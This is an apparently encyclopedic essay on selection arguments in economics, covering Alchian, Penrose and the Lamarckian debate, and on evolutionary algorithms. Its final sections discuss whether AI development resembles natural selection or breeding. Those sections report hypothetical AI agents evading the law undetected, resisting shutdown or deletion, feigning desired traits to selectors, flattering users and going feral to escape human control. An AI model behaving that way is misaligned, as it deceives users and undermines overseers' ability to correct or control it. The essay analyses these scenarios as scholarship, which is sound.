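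Alchian's reply weakens as the economist's predictions become more exact. Enke expected the survivors to come close to the best possible policy. To work out how many workers and machines that policy requires, an economist needs figures for costs and demand, and managers usually know their own costs better than she does. Figures good enough for her forecast are probably good enough for their decisions. An economist therefore can't easily claim both that managers are too ignorant to maximize profit and that economists know in detail what maximizing it would involve. Alchian mostly avoided this difficulty by predicting only directions of change. Enke did not, and Friedman's hypothesis has the same problem whenever an economist uses it to predict a particular price or output.

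Even when managers learn what economists know, the economists' prediction may still come true. If every driver asks for directions, all the traffic will be on the road with petrol sooner than Alchian expected. Selection would not be the cause, because no driver has run out of fuel. Shared knowledge can also make a prediction wrong, since the pumps may run dry if all the drivers arrive at once.

The economist Fred Weston took a middle position in 1954, which Garcia Gojon quotes with approval. Weston agreed that managers cannot maximize profit under uncertainty, but he thought they could still form opinions about what is likely, spread their risks and keep a margin of safety. If so, managers know something useful but not enough to identify the best action, and how much they know is an empirical question.

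### Whether business growth looks natural

Penrose also had a political worry, that biological analogies draw attention away from human decisions and public policy and surround the growth of firms with "an aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability". In a footnote she cited the historian Richard Hofstadter, whose book on social Darwinism quotes John D. Rockefeller (in fact, the speaker was his son) as calling the growth of a large business "merely a survival of the fittest". The son compared it to a prize rose, which a gardener can grow only by sacrificing the buds around it. Penrose acknowledged that Alchian had tried to avoid value judgments of this kind, but thought his analogy was open to the same basic objections.

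Levallois argues that later commentators have consistently ignored this part of the article, and he connects it with Penrose's life at the time. In 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy accused her friend and colleague Owen Lattimore of being the top Soviet agent in the United States. In January 1953, a month after her article appeared, Penrose became secretary of the fund that paid for Lattimore's defence. Levallois does not claim that these events caused her to reject biological analogies, and says he has no direct evidence that they did.

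People can misuse a correct explanation, so Penrose's worry is not evidence that selection arguments are false. Nor do these arguments imply that any outcome is inevitable, because which firms survive depends on their surroundings, including the law. Selection may favor sellers with aggressive agents until a legislature bans selling below cost, and then favor sellers with mild ones.

But people do draw the inference that Penrose feared. Manne and Zywicki, for example, argued from the survival of odd business practices that regulators should hesitate to interfere. That follows only if what helps a firm survive is also good for everyone else, but a seller may survive very well when its agent ruins its rivals and then doubles its prices.

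### Growth as something managers seek

Penrose set out her own approach in a 1955 article. She agreed with the "biological economists", her term for Alchian and Kenneth Boulding, that firms have an inherent tendency to grow. Unlike them, she attributed growth to human motivation, usually the businessman's search for profits.

Penrose developed this idea in her book *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), which, according to *Knowledge Creation in the Learning Firm*, grew out of her observations at the Hercules Powder Company. In her account, managers look for profitable ways to use the resources and knowledge their firm already has. The supply of experienced managers limits how fast the firm can expand, because part of what they know comes from working together in that firm, and the firm cannot hire that knowledge from outside. Suppose a firm has 20 such managers, and each can train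 one newcomer in two years while still doing the job. After two years it has at most 40. If it hires 200 strangers instead, it still has only 20 managers who know how to run the business.

Penrose's theory explains how a single firm grows, whereas Alchian wanted to predict what a whole industry would look like. The two can be combined. If some firms train managers faster than others, they will grow faster, and the industry will gradually resemble them more. This is selection through unequal growth, even though every step in each firm's expansion was deliberate. Levallois notes that several later writers have found it ironic that Penrose, a critic of biological analogies, produced a theory so compatible with evolutionary economics.

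In the 1950s the economist Murray Rothbard reviewed grant proposals for a foundation, including a plan by Penrose and Machlup to study how firms grow. According to *Penrose (1959) Golden Anniversary* (2009), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets, Rothbard thought the plan did not fit Penrose's earlier warnings, while the management scholar Joseph Mahoney later found no inconsistency. Mahoney's reading is better, since Penrose had objected in 1952 to theories of the firm that leave out human purpose, and her own theory is built around that purpose.

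Late in life, Penrose became friendlier to evolutionary economics. In a foreword to the 1995 edition of her book, she welcomed its spread and described the growth of firms as "essentially an evolutionary process". She meant that a firm's knowledge accumulates, so its past affects what it can do next. In the same sentence, she placed this process "in the context of the purposive firm" and did not mention the elimination of firms that fail. She had accepted the word "evolutionary" but still held that managers choose on purpose.

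Penrose later told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion of biological analogies. By his account, she no longer took human deliberation for granted and had become fascinated by attempts to explain human consciousness, including evolutionary ones. An evolutionary explanation of how managers came to have purposes would be compatible with her 1952 objection, because those purposes would still affect what firms do. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) have since argued that only variation, selection and inheritance can explain how populations of varied, replicating entities evolve, in both society and nature.

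## Whether economic selection is Lamarckian

Penrose objected that managers choose on purpose, while other critics point out that firms can pass on what they learn. A firm that finds a better way to set prices can keep it, teach it to new staff and use it in every branch it opens, whereas a giraffe that stretches for high leaves does not have longer-necked calves as a result. Many social scientists therefore call economic evolution Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck (1744–1829), who believed that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

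If economic selection is Lamarckian, an industry can change without any firm failing. Sellers with mild pricing agents could learn to price aggressively and pass on what they learned. An economist who counted only bankruptcies would miss the cause of the change.

### What Nelson and Winter claimed

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter did much to popularize the label "Lamarckian" in economics, and their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* is the starting point for most later work in the field. They called their theory "unabashedly Lamarckian" (quoted in Baskerville 2007, *Icons of Repute*), meaning that firms can pass on acquired traits and that new practices tend to appear when firms are in trouble.

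Firms in their models keep the same routines as long as profits are satisfactory. When profits fall too low, a firm looks for a better routine, either by altering its own methods or by copying another firm's. If the new routine looks more profitable, the firm adopts it and keeps using it in later years. Profitable firms also expand while others shrink, so the theory combines learning inside firms with selection among them.

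Failure can prompt useful change even if nobody has foresight, because firms only have to notice the failure and keep whatever ends it. Suppose 100 sellers with mild agents are losing money, and each year those still losing money toss a coin to choose between a mild agent and an aggressive one. Aggressive agents are profitable, so sellers that get one stop tossing. About 50 sellers have aggressive agents after one year and about 75 after two, although none has closed and none knew beforehand which agent would work.

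In this account, "inheritance" mostly means that a firm retains this year's learning into the next year. Critics later objected to the word because the process involves no parent or offspring.

### Three meanings of the label

People who call economic change Lamarckian may mean that firms inherit acquired traits, that new variants arise in response to a need, or that change is deliberate. These claims are independent, but people often offer evidence for one as if it supported all three.

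Inheritance of acquired traits means that offspring have a trait because their parent developed it during its life. The idea was older than Lamarck, and Darwin believed it too. Most biologists gave it up after August Weismann's work in the 1890s, because there is no known general way for a stretched neck to alter the genes in an egg or sperm cell.

Baskerville, following the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, includes variation directed at a need in the common understanding of Lamarckism. Variation is directed in this sense when new traits tend to arise where they would be useful.

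Change by will is the meaning of "Lamarckian" closest to Penrose's objection, but it has the weakest connection with Lamarck. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Dismantling Lamarckism*, trace it to Lamarck's hostile critic Georges Cuvier. Lamarck wrote that use strengthens an organ and disuse weakens it, which doesn't require the animal to wish for the change.

Economic selection can be called Lamarckian because acquired traits are inherited, because changes respond to needs, or because changes are intended, but these features need not occur together. Suppose a clerk in a shoe shop puts the wrong price on a pair of shoes, sales jump, and the owner makes that price standard in every branch. The branches inherit an acquired trait, but the original change was unintended and did not respond to a need. A pricing agent that automatically cuts prices when sales fall responds to a need without having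 a will. An engineer who redesigns an agent before it has sold anything makes a deliberate, directed change, but the agent has not yet acquired any traits through use that it could pass on.

### Alchian's warning about Lysenkoism

In a 1950 footnote, Alchian used "Lysenkoism" to mean the mistake of treating survivors' good adaptation as proof that they changed to fit their surroundings. The term refers to Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist who taught that plants pass on characteristics they acquire from their surroundings. The Soviet authorities suppressed genetics in his favour in 1948.

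In the example of rising wages, the number of workers per machine would have fallen just as far if each labour-heavy firm had bought three machines and dismissed three workers instead of closing. An economist can tell which happened only by following individual firms.

The footnote is consistent with firms changing. In Alchian's theory, imitation takes the place of heredity, and a firm that imitates a rival's mark-up may be copying a practice the rival adopted only last year. Acquired practices can therefore spread in his theory, although he did not call this Lamarckian.

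### Hodgson and Knudsen's test

Hodgson and Knudsen concentrate on inheritance because, in their view, the other meanings of "Lamarckian" do not conflict with Darwin. Many animals anticipate and choose, and Darwinism requires only that their intentions have causes. Lamarckism and Darwinism are also compatible as they define them, since a population could inherit acquired traits and still undergo selection.

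Hodgson and Knudsen (2011), in *Agreeing on generalised Darwinism*, first separate inheritance from contagion. A dog that catches fleas and gives some to another dog has passed on something it acquired, but no biologist would call this Lamarckian. The same goes for colds and contagious laughter. Excluding such cases requires a distinction between an organism's genotype, the instructions it carries, and its phenotype, the traits those instructions help to produce. The fleas affect the second dog's body without changing its genes.

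Hodgson and Knudsen look for the same distinction in firms. They treat a routine as a stored disposition to act a certain way in certain circumstances, and the resulting action as the trait. If a shoe shop's rule is to add a tenth to its costs, the rule is the routine, and charging $44 for a pair that cost $40 is the trait.

Lamarckian inheritance then requires two steps. A trait that has developed must alter the organism's own instructions so that they favour the trait more strongly, and reproduction must pass the altered instructions on. For a giraffe's long neck to count, the parent's stretching must have strengthened the tendency to grow one that the offspring inherits. Inheriting the tendency is not enough, because ordinary giraffes inherit it too.

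To show how demanding Lamarckian inheritance is, Hodgson and Knudsen imagine a planet where giraffes' necks lengthen in every generation. If calves inherited everything their parents had acquired, they would have rheumatism and failing eyesight, and their necks would be too long for the womb. So parents can pass on only some acquired traits. There must also be a way to translate a longer neck into exactly the right inherited instructions, since a small error might produce larger feet instead.

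They then consider what might serve as instructions in society. Following the philosopher David Hull, they argue that the spread of ideas is not Lamarckian, whether ideas are instructions or traits. If ideas are instructions, people who spread them are copying instructions rather than acquired traits, and if ideas are traits, they spread by contagion.

Habits are harder to classify because behaviour does alter the stored instructions. Someone learning a language imitates a teacher and gradually forms habits by repeating what she hears. But she copies what the teacher says and does, so she learns the same thing from a given sentence whether or not practice has recently changed the teacher's own habits. Hodgson and Knudsen therefore call the step from behaviour to habit a "causal cul-de-sac", meaning that it happens but is not how the behaviour reaches the next person. They extend the argument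 to routines, because firms rarely write down everything their staff know, and other firms have to learn much of it by watching and practising.

This is why they call the label "Lamarckian" "misleading (rather than strictly wrong)". People and firms do encode acquired behaviour in their habits and routines, but the label suggests that this explains how the behaviour spreads.

Hodgson and Knudsen accept that the step preserves the capacity to repeat a behaviour, but the argument understates how much this can matter for a firm. Few rivals will see a price that a shop tries for one afternoon, but they have years to copy it if the shop makes it a rule.

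### Copying a price and copying a rule

Suppose the shoe shop has a written rule to price shoes at a tenth above cost, so a pair that costs the shop $40 sells for $44. Sales fall, the manager tries $42, and customers return. She then changes the rule to add only a twentieth. One rival copies the $42 price, and another hires a clerk from the shop, who brings the written rule with him.

For now, both rivals charge $42. But if more expensive leather raises the cost of a pair to $50, the shop and the rival with the rule will both charge $52.50, while the rival that copied the price will lose $8 on every pair until it notices.

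Hodgson and Knudsen say that copying a written procedure is not Lamarckian because it transmits only instructions. That is correct if the manager thought up the new rule and never tried it. But in this example, the shop first learned from selling at $42, the manager wrote the lesson into the rule, and the rival acquired the lesson by copying the rule. Both of Hodgson and Knudsen's steps took place. The table compares this case with variations on it.

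| What happens | Inheritance of an acquired trait | Directed at a need | Change by will |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager tries $42 and rewrites the rule; a rival copies the rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The manager tries $42 and rewrites the rule; a rival copies the price | Strictly yes, but misleading | Yes | Yes |
| The manager tries $42 without changing the rule; a rival copies the price | No | Yes | Yes |
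| The manager rewrites the rule without trying it; a rival copies the rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| A clerk misprints the price as $42 and the shop makes it the rule; a rival copies the rule | Yes | No | No |

The last two columns describe how the shop's original change came about, so they stay the same whatever the rival copies. Someone who uses "Lamarckian" in either of those senses can apply it to the first four cases without knowing anything about inheritance. But to predict what the rivals will charge when costs rise, an economist needs to know what they copied.

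### Whether purpose can replace selection

Some organization theorists argue that Darwin's theory doesn't cover economic change, because economic change involves planning and learning. Hodgson and Knudsen reply, much as Bickhard and Campbell did about foresight, that purpose is a product of earlier selection. If giraffes could lengthen their necks by willpower, they would want longer necks only because giraffes that wanted them had survived better.

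The inheritance of acquired traits also needs selection to produce improvement. Most accidental changes to an animal's body are injuries, so a species that inherited all of them would soon deteriorate. Hodgson and Knudsen quote Richard Dawkins's remark that Lamarckian theory can explain improvement only by "riding on the back of the Darwinian theory". Similarly, a shop that wrote every change of practice into its rules would preserve its staff's shortcuts and panicked responses to bad weeks along with its improvements.

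But selection can also happen inside a firm, without competition between firms. A manager can review the changes at the end of each month and keep the ones she likes, and her criterion may not be profit. Hodgson and Knudsen therefore make a good case that purposeful change depends on selection somewhere, now or in the past, but Alchian and Friedman needed the more specific claim that markets remove the firms whose managers choose badly.

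### The replies

Baskerville defends the Lamarckian label with an argument Gould made in 1987. Gould held that cultural change is much faster than biological change, that it is direct and Lamarckian in form, and that its lineages have a different shape because cultures can borrow from one another, while separate species rarely merge. Baskerville adds that markets and institutions neither produce offspring in their own likeness nor die. The lack of offspring also counts against her own label, because without offspring there is no inheritance of acquired traits. Her case is stronger for directed variation, which Hodgson and Knudsen do not dispute.

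She also reports Vromen's 1995 proposal to describe Nelson and Winter's theory as a combination of natural selection and adaptive learning. This description keeps everything Nelson and Winter wanted to say about firms and lets an economist ask how much of a particular change came from each process.

Nelson (2007) commented on *Dismantling Lamarckism* in the journal that had published it, and Hodgson and Knudsen replied in the same issue with *Evolutionary theorizing beyond Lamarckism* (2007). In 2011, the economist Pavel Pelikan wrote that most evolutionary economists consider social and economic evolution partly Lamarckian, and that he found Hodgson and Knudsen's dissent difficult to understand. He also thought they paid too much attention to replication, the copying of instructions from one carrier to another.

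Hodgson and Knudsen answered that Pelikan had misread them, since they had always accepted that acquired behaviour can change habits and routines. Pelikan had also written of instructions that spread and rules that people imitate, and they considered this to be replication under other names. In *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*, Hodgson corrected a similar misreading by Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution and had described Hodgson and Knudsen's position as "strictly non-Lamarckian".

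The two sides seem to disagree little on substance here. Pelikan told Hodgson and Knudsen in an email that he had wanted to distance himself from them to sell Darwinism to economists. They pointed out that 66 articles in 121 economics journals used "Lamarckism" or "Lamarckian", while 1,522 used "Darwinism" or "Darwinian". Those figures show which words economists prefer, but not how firms acquire their practices.

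In 2017 the political scientist Shiping Tang argued that social evolution is neither purely Darwinian nor purely Lamarckian, and that recent discoveries make a pure label doubtful even in biology. Some organisms, for example, pass on chemical marks that affect how genes work without altering the genes. Tang proposed "generalized evolutionism" as a name broad enough to cover both social and biological evolution, and reported that Nelson was comfortable with the term.

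Calling economic selection "Lamarckian" does not help predict what an industry will do if the label fits every case. Tang's distinction between retention and inheritance is more useful. An organism can retain something from one round to the next without reproducing, whereas inheritance requires a new generation. A firm that keeps its improved pricing rule retains it, and a new branch or spin-off that receives the rule from the firm inherits it. Most of what Nelson and Winter called inheritance is retention. A selection argument can work with either, provided the rule lasts long enough.

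### Lamarckian and Baldwinian algorithms

Computer scientists can build both kinds of inheritance and compare them. An evolutionary algorithm copies a population of candidate solutions to a problem with random changes and keeps the best. Some versions add a local search, which improves each new candidate in small steps before the algorithm decides whether to keep it. The local search corresponds to learning during an organism's life.

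In the Lamarckian version, a candidate improved by local search replaces the original, so later candidates can inherit the improvement. In the Baldwinian version, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, the algorithm scores the original by how good it becomes after the search but stores it unimproved. A plain Darwinian version has no local search.

| Version | Candidate that receives the score | Candidate that the algorithm stores and copies |
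|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Original | Original |
| Baldwinian | Improved | Original |
| Lamarckian | Improved | Improved |

A retail chain would be Baldwinian if branch managers improved on the pricing rules they were given, customers' spending determined which branches stayed open, and head office gave new branches only the survivors' original rules. It would be Lamarckian if head office passed on the improvements to new branches.

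*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) used a simulation to show that learning can guide evolution even when nothing learned is written back into the stored instructions. A candidate that starts close to a good solution has an advantage because it can learn the rest. Without learning, it may do no better than one that starts far away. Over many generations, the stored instructions can therefore move towards what individuals previously had to learn. Peter Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* describes this process, the Baldwin effect, as somewhat Lamarckian in its results but not in its mechanism. Unlike the Baldwin effect, Lamarckian inheritance requires a way to work backwards from a changed trait to the instructions that would produce it.

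In 1994 Darrell Whitley, Scott Gordon and Keith Mathias showed that writing improvements back can be a disadvantage. They analysed small problems, including one with 16 possible solutions, which was designed to lead a search away from the best one. The Darwinian and Lamarckian versions could both settle on an inferior solution while the Baldwinian version found the best. Results for neural networks were more mixed. In *Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect in Evolutionary Neural Networks*, Castillo, Arenas and colleagues found that the Baldwinian version produced the networks with the fewest errors, but it took longer and the networks were larger.

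Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026) ran a much bigger comparison in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, using two standard problems about networks of points joined by links. In the independent-set problem, the algorithm looks for the largest group of points with no links between them. In the maximum-cut problem, it divides the points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. They ran each version of the algorithm three times on each of 7,500 test networks per type, with 40,000 evaluations per run. The table gives some of the average scores, where higher is better, along with those of specialised solvers.

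| Problem and type of network | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Baldwinian | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set, small Erdős–Rényi | 26.47 | 30.37 | 33.00 | 33.60 |
| Independent set, large Erdős–Rényi | 30.73 | 37.79 | 42.06 | 45.64 |
| Independent set, large RB | 31.20 | 37.14 | 36.89 | 42.55 |
| Maximum cut, large Erdős–Rényi | 23,548.9 | 23,862.1 | 23,857.0 | 23,884.0 |

Erdős–Rényi and RB are two ways to generate random networks. On the large Erdős–Rényi networks, the Baldwinian version found independent sets 11 per cent larger than the Lamarckian version did. On the large RB networks the Lamarckian version was slightly ahead, and on maximum cut the two were almost equal. The Darwinian version did worst throughout, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because, in the independent-set problem, the local search removes points until no two are linked, and the Darwinian version had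 no such repair step. The Baldwinian version also used the most computing time.

Benito and colleagues prove a result that helps explain the Baldwinian advantage. The task is to turn a string of *n* zeros and ones into all ones. The string is divided into blocks of *k* digits, and the algorithm gets full credit for each completed block, counting from the left. In the first unfinished block, however, fewer ones give a higher score, so a search that follows the score fills the block with zeros and gets stuck.

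With blocks of four, the Darwinian version can escape a block of zeros only if a single mutation turns all four into ones. The Lamarckian version needs a single mutation to turn three into ones, because the local search then changes the fourth. The Baldwinian version can make the changes one at a time. The local search would turn a block with one or two ones back into zeros, so it scores the same as a block of zeros, but the algorithm stores it with the ones still in place. Once the stored block has two ones, adding a third lets the local search complete it.

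The expected number of rounds grows in proportion to *n*^(*k*+1) for the Darwinian version, *n*^*k* for the Lamarckian and *n*² for the Baldwinian. For long strings with blocks of four, doubling the length therefore multiplies the number of rounds by about 32, 16 and 4. Rounds that include a local search need more evaluations. If each search step takes *n* evaluations, the Baldwinian version is the slowest for blocks of two, level with the others for blocks of three, and the fastest for blocks of four or more.

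Hodgson and Knudsen had expected limits on Lamarckian inheritance for a similar reason. They thought it could lock a species into an inferior solution too quickly. Likewise, a firm that rewrites its pricing rule after every small improvement could get stuck with a rule that only a large change would improve. The algorithms can get stuck this way, but they solve puzzles whose scoring never changes. In a real market, a firm that stores its lessons has the advantage of not having to relearn them.

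### Fine-tuned models and lessons learned in conversation

*Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023) classifies evolving AI programs as Lamarckian because they are often driven by more than replication and random mutation. That standard is too loose, because it covers any program whose engineers choose their changes with care, whether or not its successors inherit anything it learned. A better test, drawn from the algorithms, is to ask what the developers store and copy.

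Suppose a seller's pricing agent is a neural network that initially sets mild prices. Engineers fine-tune it, meaning they train the existing network further, using the results of its own sales. Aggressive prices earned more, so the training adjusts the weights to make such prices more likely. The seller then copies the new weights to 50 other markets, where the copies price aggressively from the start. This meets Hodgson and Knudsen's test, because the agent's behaviour in use has changed its stored instructions and the copies inherit that change.

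Hodgson and Knudsen doubted that nature could translate an acquired trait back into the instructions that would reproduce it. Backpropagation does something close to this for a neural network, but it is not perfectly selective, because the same weights affect many behaviours. Training an agent to price aggressively might also make it ruder to customers who complain.

The classification is less clear if the engineers write examples of aggressive pricing and train the agent on them before it has sold anything. The copies still inherit what the agent learned, so this is Lamarckian inheritance if training counts as part of the agent's life. If training is instead part of building the agent, the engineers are more like the manager who rewrites a rule at her desk.

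An agent can also learn within a conversation while its weights stay the same. A manager might tell it that a certain rival gives way whenever the shop cuts its prices, and the agent then prices aggressively until the conversation ends. A copy made from its weights does not inherit this lesson and starts out mild. If the seller tests many agents in such conversations and copies the weights of those that do best, the process is Baldwinian. Later agents may learn aggression more quickly, but each still has to learn it.

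The manager could instead save her notes from the conversation and give them to every new agent. Because the notes would then be part of what successors are built from, the new agents would inherit the lesson without any change to their weights. A firm that wants to remove an aggressive habit from its agents may therefore have to check its saved instructions and training data as well as retrain the weights.

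## Whether AI development resembles natural selection or breeding

When engineers retrain a pricing agent and copy its weights to 50 markets, they decide which agent will have successors. Writers on AI disagree about how much such decisions matter. Some expect competition among developers to make AI systems selfish, no matter who approves each release, just as competition in the wild has made many animals selfish. Others compare developers to dog breeders, who can produce a gentle animal if they want one. Both camps accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for evolution.

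### Hendrycks's argument from competition

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. Because natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, he argues, the most influential AI agents would then probably be selfish.

Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Agents will vary because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. New agents will resemble old ones because developers copy weights, imitate rivals, and reuse designs and training data even when they train a model from scratch. Some agents will spread faster than others, perhaps because they are cheaper, more accurate or harder to get rid of.

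By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no intention. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, unknowingly makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it.

In one of Hendrycks's hypothetical cases, companies give their agents goals along with limits such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent can do everything a law-abiding one can, plus some things that are profitable but illegal, so it tends to earn more, and rivals copy it or lose business. This assumes that the agent is good at judging what it can get away with, since one large fine could cancel many small gains. In another case, one AI is easy to switch off and another has become part of a firm's daily operations.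 The second is more likely to survive, even if nobody chose it for being hard to remove.

His historical evidence is that developers have repeatedly given up safety properties for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves and could do far more, but even their makers did not fully understand them. This supports the claim that competition influences developers' choices, but it does not show that the systems are selfish, since a system can be opaque without being selfish.

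Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also broad. He counts an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless as often behaving selfishly, which would make a power loom selfish too. AIs that are selfish in this sense will almost certainly spread, but that does not show that AIs will seek power or resist being switched off.

In an appendix, Hendrycks explains why he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection. He argues that people nominally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices reflect competition more than their own wishes. On this view, he writes, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection." A developer who selects against selfishness may end up with less successful agents, while somebody else builds the more successful ones. Hendrycks also quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial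 selection has no theoretical importance within biology, though his argument does not rely on it. The argument depends on competition, and he accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the outcome he fears.

### What dog breeding shows

Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek. Owners often killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked people, so these dogs were less likely to have puppies. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's minimal sense to show that AI systems will evolve, but his prediction that they will become selfish requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

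The difference matters because it affects whether selfishness evolves. In the wild, an animal that fights for food and avoids danger usually leaves more offspring. Under breeding, a dog that fights for food may leave none if its owner dislikes fighting. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man selects only for his own good", whereas nature selects for the good of the organism.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats qualify only partly, because most choose their own mates. In 2024 Boudry and Friederich judged that AI systems were domesticated because people decided which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-5 did not arise from copies of GPT-4 that varied slightly and competed in the wild.

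They warn that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army may fully control the reproduction of AI systems that it selects for lethality, and some dog breeds are dangerous because people wanted them to be. Similarly, a seller that wants to ruin its rivals can breed a pricing agent that does so. Their argument is about the source of the danger, since if an agent is aggressive because its owner selects for aggression, a law or a new owner can change the criterion.

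Hendrycks suggests that an agent might work out what its selectors want and pretend to have those traits. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent must already be selfish, so its pretence cannot explain how it became selfish. A Darwinian explanation would require each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good objection to Hendrycks's account of where selfishness comes from. It is less reassuring about deception, because Boudry and Friederich leave open the possibility that an agent could acquire selfish aims in some other way.

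### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich describe how evolutionary processes differ using a "Darwinian space", which they borrow from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. Each dimension of the space is a way in which a process can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection. One is how accurately the process copies its members. Another is how much success depends on a member's own features rather than on accident, which is how Alchian's travellers differ from Borel's coin-tossers. The table compares three processes on the dimensions that matter most for AI.

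| | Wild animals | Dog breeding | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size of inherited changes | Small | Small | Often a large redesign |
| Where new members get their traits | Parents | Parents | Many sources, including competitors |
| Who directs selection | Nobody | Breeders | Developers, customers and regulators |

On all three, AI development is further from the textbook case than wild animals are. Boudry and Friederich infer that natural selection "loses traction" as developers borrow improvements from one another and lines of descent become tangled. But borrowing can also speed up adaptation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that bacteria acquire resistance to antibiotics by taking genes from quite different lineages. If every seller can copy a competitor's aggressive pricing rule, aggressive pricing may spread sooner than if each seller had to develop its own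 rule.

Boudry and Friederich consider the direction given by intelligent agents the most important dimension, and they think directed selection matters more than directed variation. This implies that even if engineers design every pricing agent with great care, aggressive agents can still take over if bankruptcy determines which ones remain. To decide whether AI systems are more like wolves or dogs, we therefore need to know who or what selects among them after the engineers have finished.

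### Selection without a plan

Much of the selection of AI systems falls between planned breeding and natural selection. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, which aims at a particular result, from unconscious selection, which only follows people's preferences. A developer who rejects pricing agents that start price wars in tests is selecting methodically. Selection is unconscious if sellers keep whichever agent seems to work well and the developer builds its next version from the most popular one. If the popular agents happen to be aggressive, the next version will probably be aggressive too, even if neither the developer nor the sellers ever discussed aggression.

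Flattery is a real example that both sides have mentioned. Hendrycks warned in 2023 that if people reward AIs for saying what people believe to be true, the AIs may learn to tell users what they want to hear. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts current systems' "sycophantic" manner as a sign of domestication, since developers, regulators and consumers all press for obedient and helpful products. Many users prefer a flattering answer when they see one, though few would ask for flattery. Hendrycks is therefore right that selection can produce a trait nobody planned, and Boudry is right that this trait exists because it pleases people.

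Hendrycks goes further and calls such traits selfish when they help an AI spread. People may grow attached to a charming AI and object when its owner wants to delete it. Boudry and Friederich would compare this to saying that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by making the dog cute. They consider this misleading, because the breeders' taste already explains why the dog is cute. The disagreement is mostly verbal, since both accounts predict that charming AIs will spread. To stop this, people would have to change either their tastes or how developers respond to those tastes.

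### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control weakens.

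Tierra is a simulated ecosystem in which computer programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, without anyone deciding which should succeed. Boudry, summarizing results cited by Müller and colleagues, reports that digital evolution of this kind has produced parasites, parasites of parasites, deception and arms races. These programs were far simpler than modern AI systems, so selfish replication does not require much intelligence. But they ran in an enclosed environment that people had built for the purpose.

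Boudry and Friederich had already conceded that such conditions would be dangerous outside an enclosure. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and the copies varied, they could "go feral", as domestic animals do when they escape and breed freely. Agents that resisted deletion would then leave more copies. Boudry and Friederich add that selection would still not be blind if highly intelligent systems planned their own successors, as they might. They are right, but people would no longer set the criterion, and a system with great foresight could select for traits that no human wants.

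Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding is safe while people remain in charge. One reason is that breeders of animals and plants mostly selected for traits such as milk or grain yield, which have no effect on people's ability to control the organism. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which may help a system evade control. Boudry replies that people have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control, because greater ability does not create a wish to dominate. Chess computers do support his point, but skill at chess gives a program no practice in dealing with people, while an agent that negotiates prices needs to anticipate what people will do. Müller and colleagues' argument is more plausible for such agents, although they would still need to explain why an agent would use its abilities against its owner.

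Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls reproduction centrally when anyone can download a model and modify it. Users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. Boudry answers that medieval farmers and dog owners had no central breeding programme either. Thousands of them made their own choices, often unconsciously, and produced a great variety of breeds. He thinks that having many selectors makes it less likely that all AIs will evolve towards one selfish type. That holds only if the selectors want different things. If a thousand sellers independently choose whichever pricing agent earns most, they will push agents in the same direction as a single breeder who cared only about profit.

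Selection can also happen in stages. A developer may select for docility, then an online platform may select for whatever keeps users watching, and a criminal for skill at fraud. Boudry accepts this, but describes the platform and the criminal as breeders with bad aims, like tobacco companies that designed addictive cigarettes. This preserves his distinction between breeding and blind selection. It also means we can infer little from the developer's good intentions about the version people eventually encounter.

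Finally, AI systems could evolve much faster than organisms. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, evolvable systems will be able to pass on acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. A pricing agent already passes on acquired traits if its copies inherit its fine-tuned weights. Faster evolution gives people less time to notice if agents become selfish, though it does not determine whether they do.

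Speed would matter most if control were incomplete. Müller and colleagues compare partial control to antibiotics, which kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. They therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be central and absolute. Boudry accepts the comparison but expects a continuing arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and points out that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. In a footnote, he acknowledges the exception of humans, who drove several large animal species to extinction. He thinks feral AIs would be in a different position because they would face domesticated AIs working for people.

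### The exchange of July 2026

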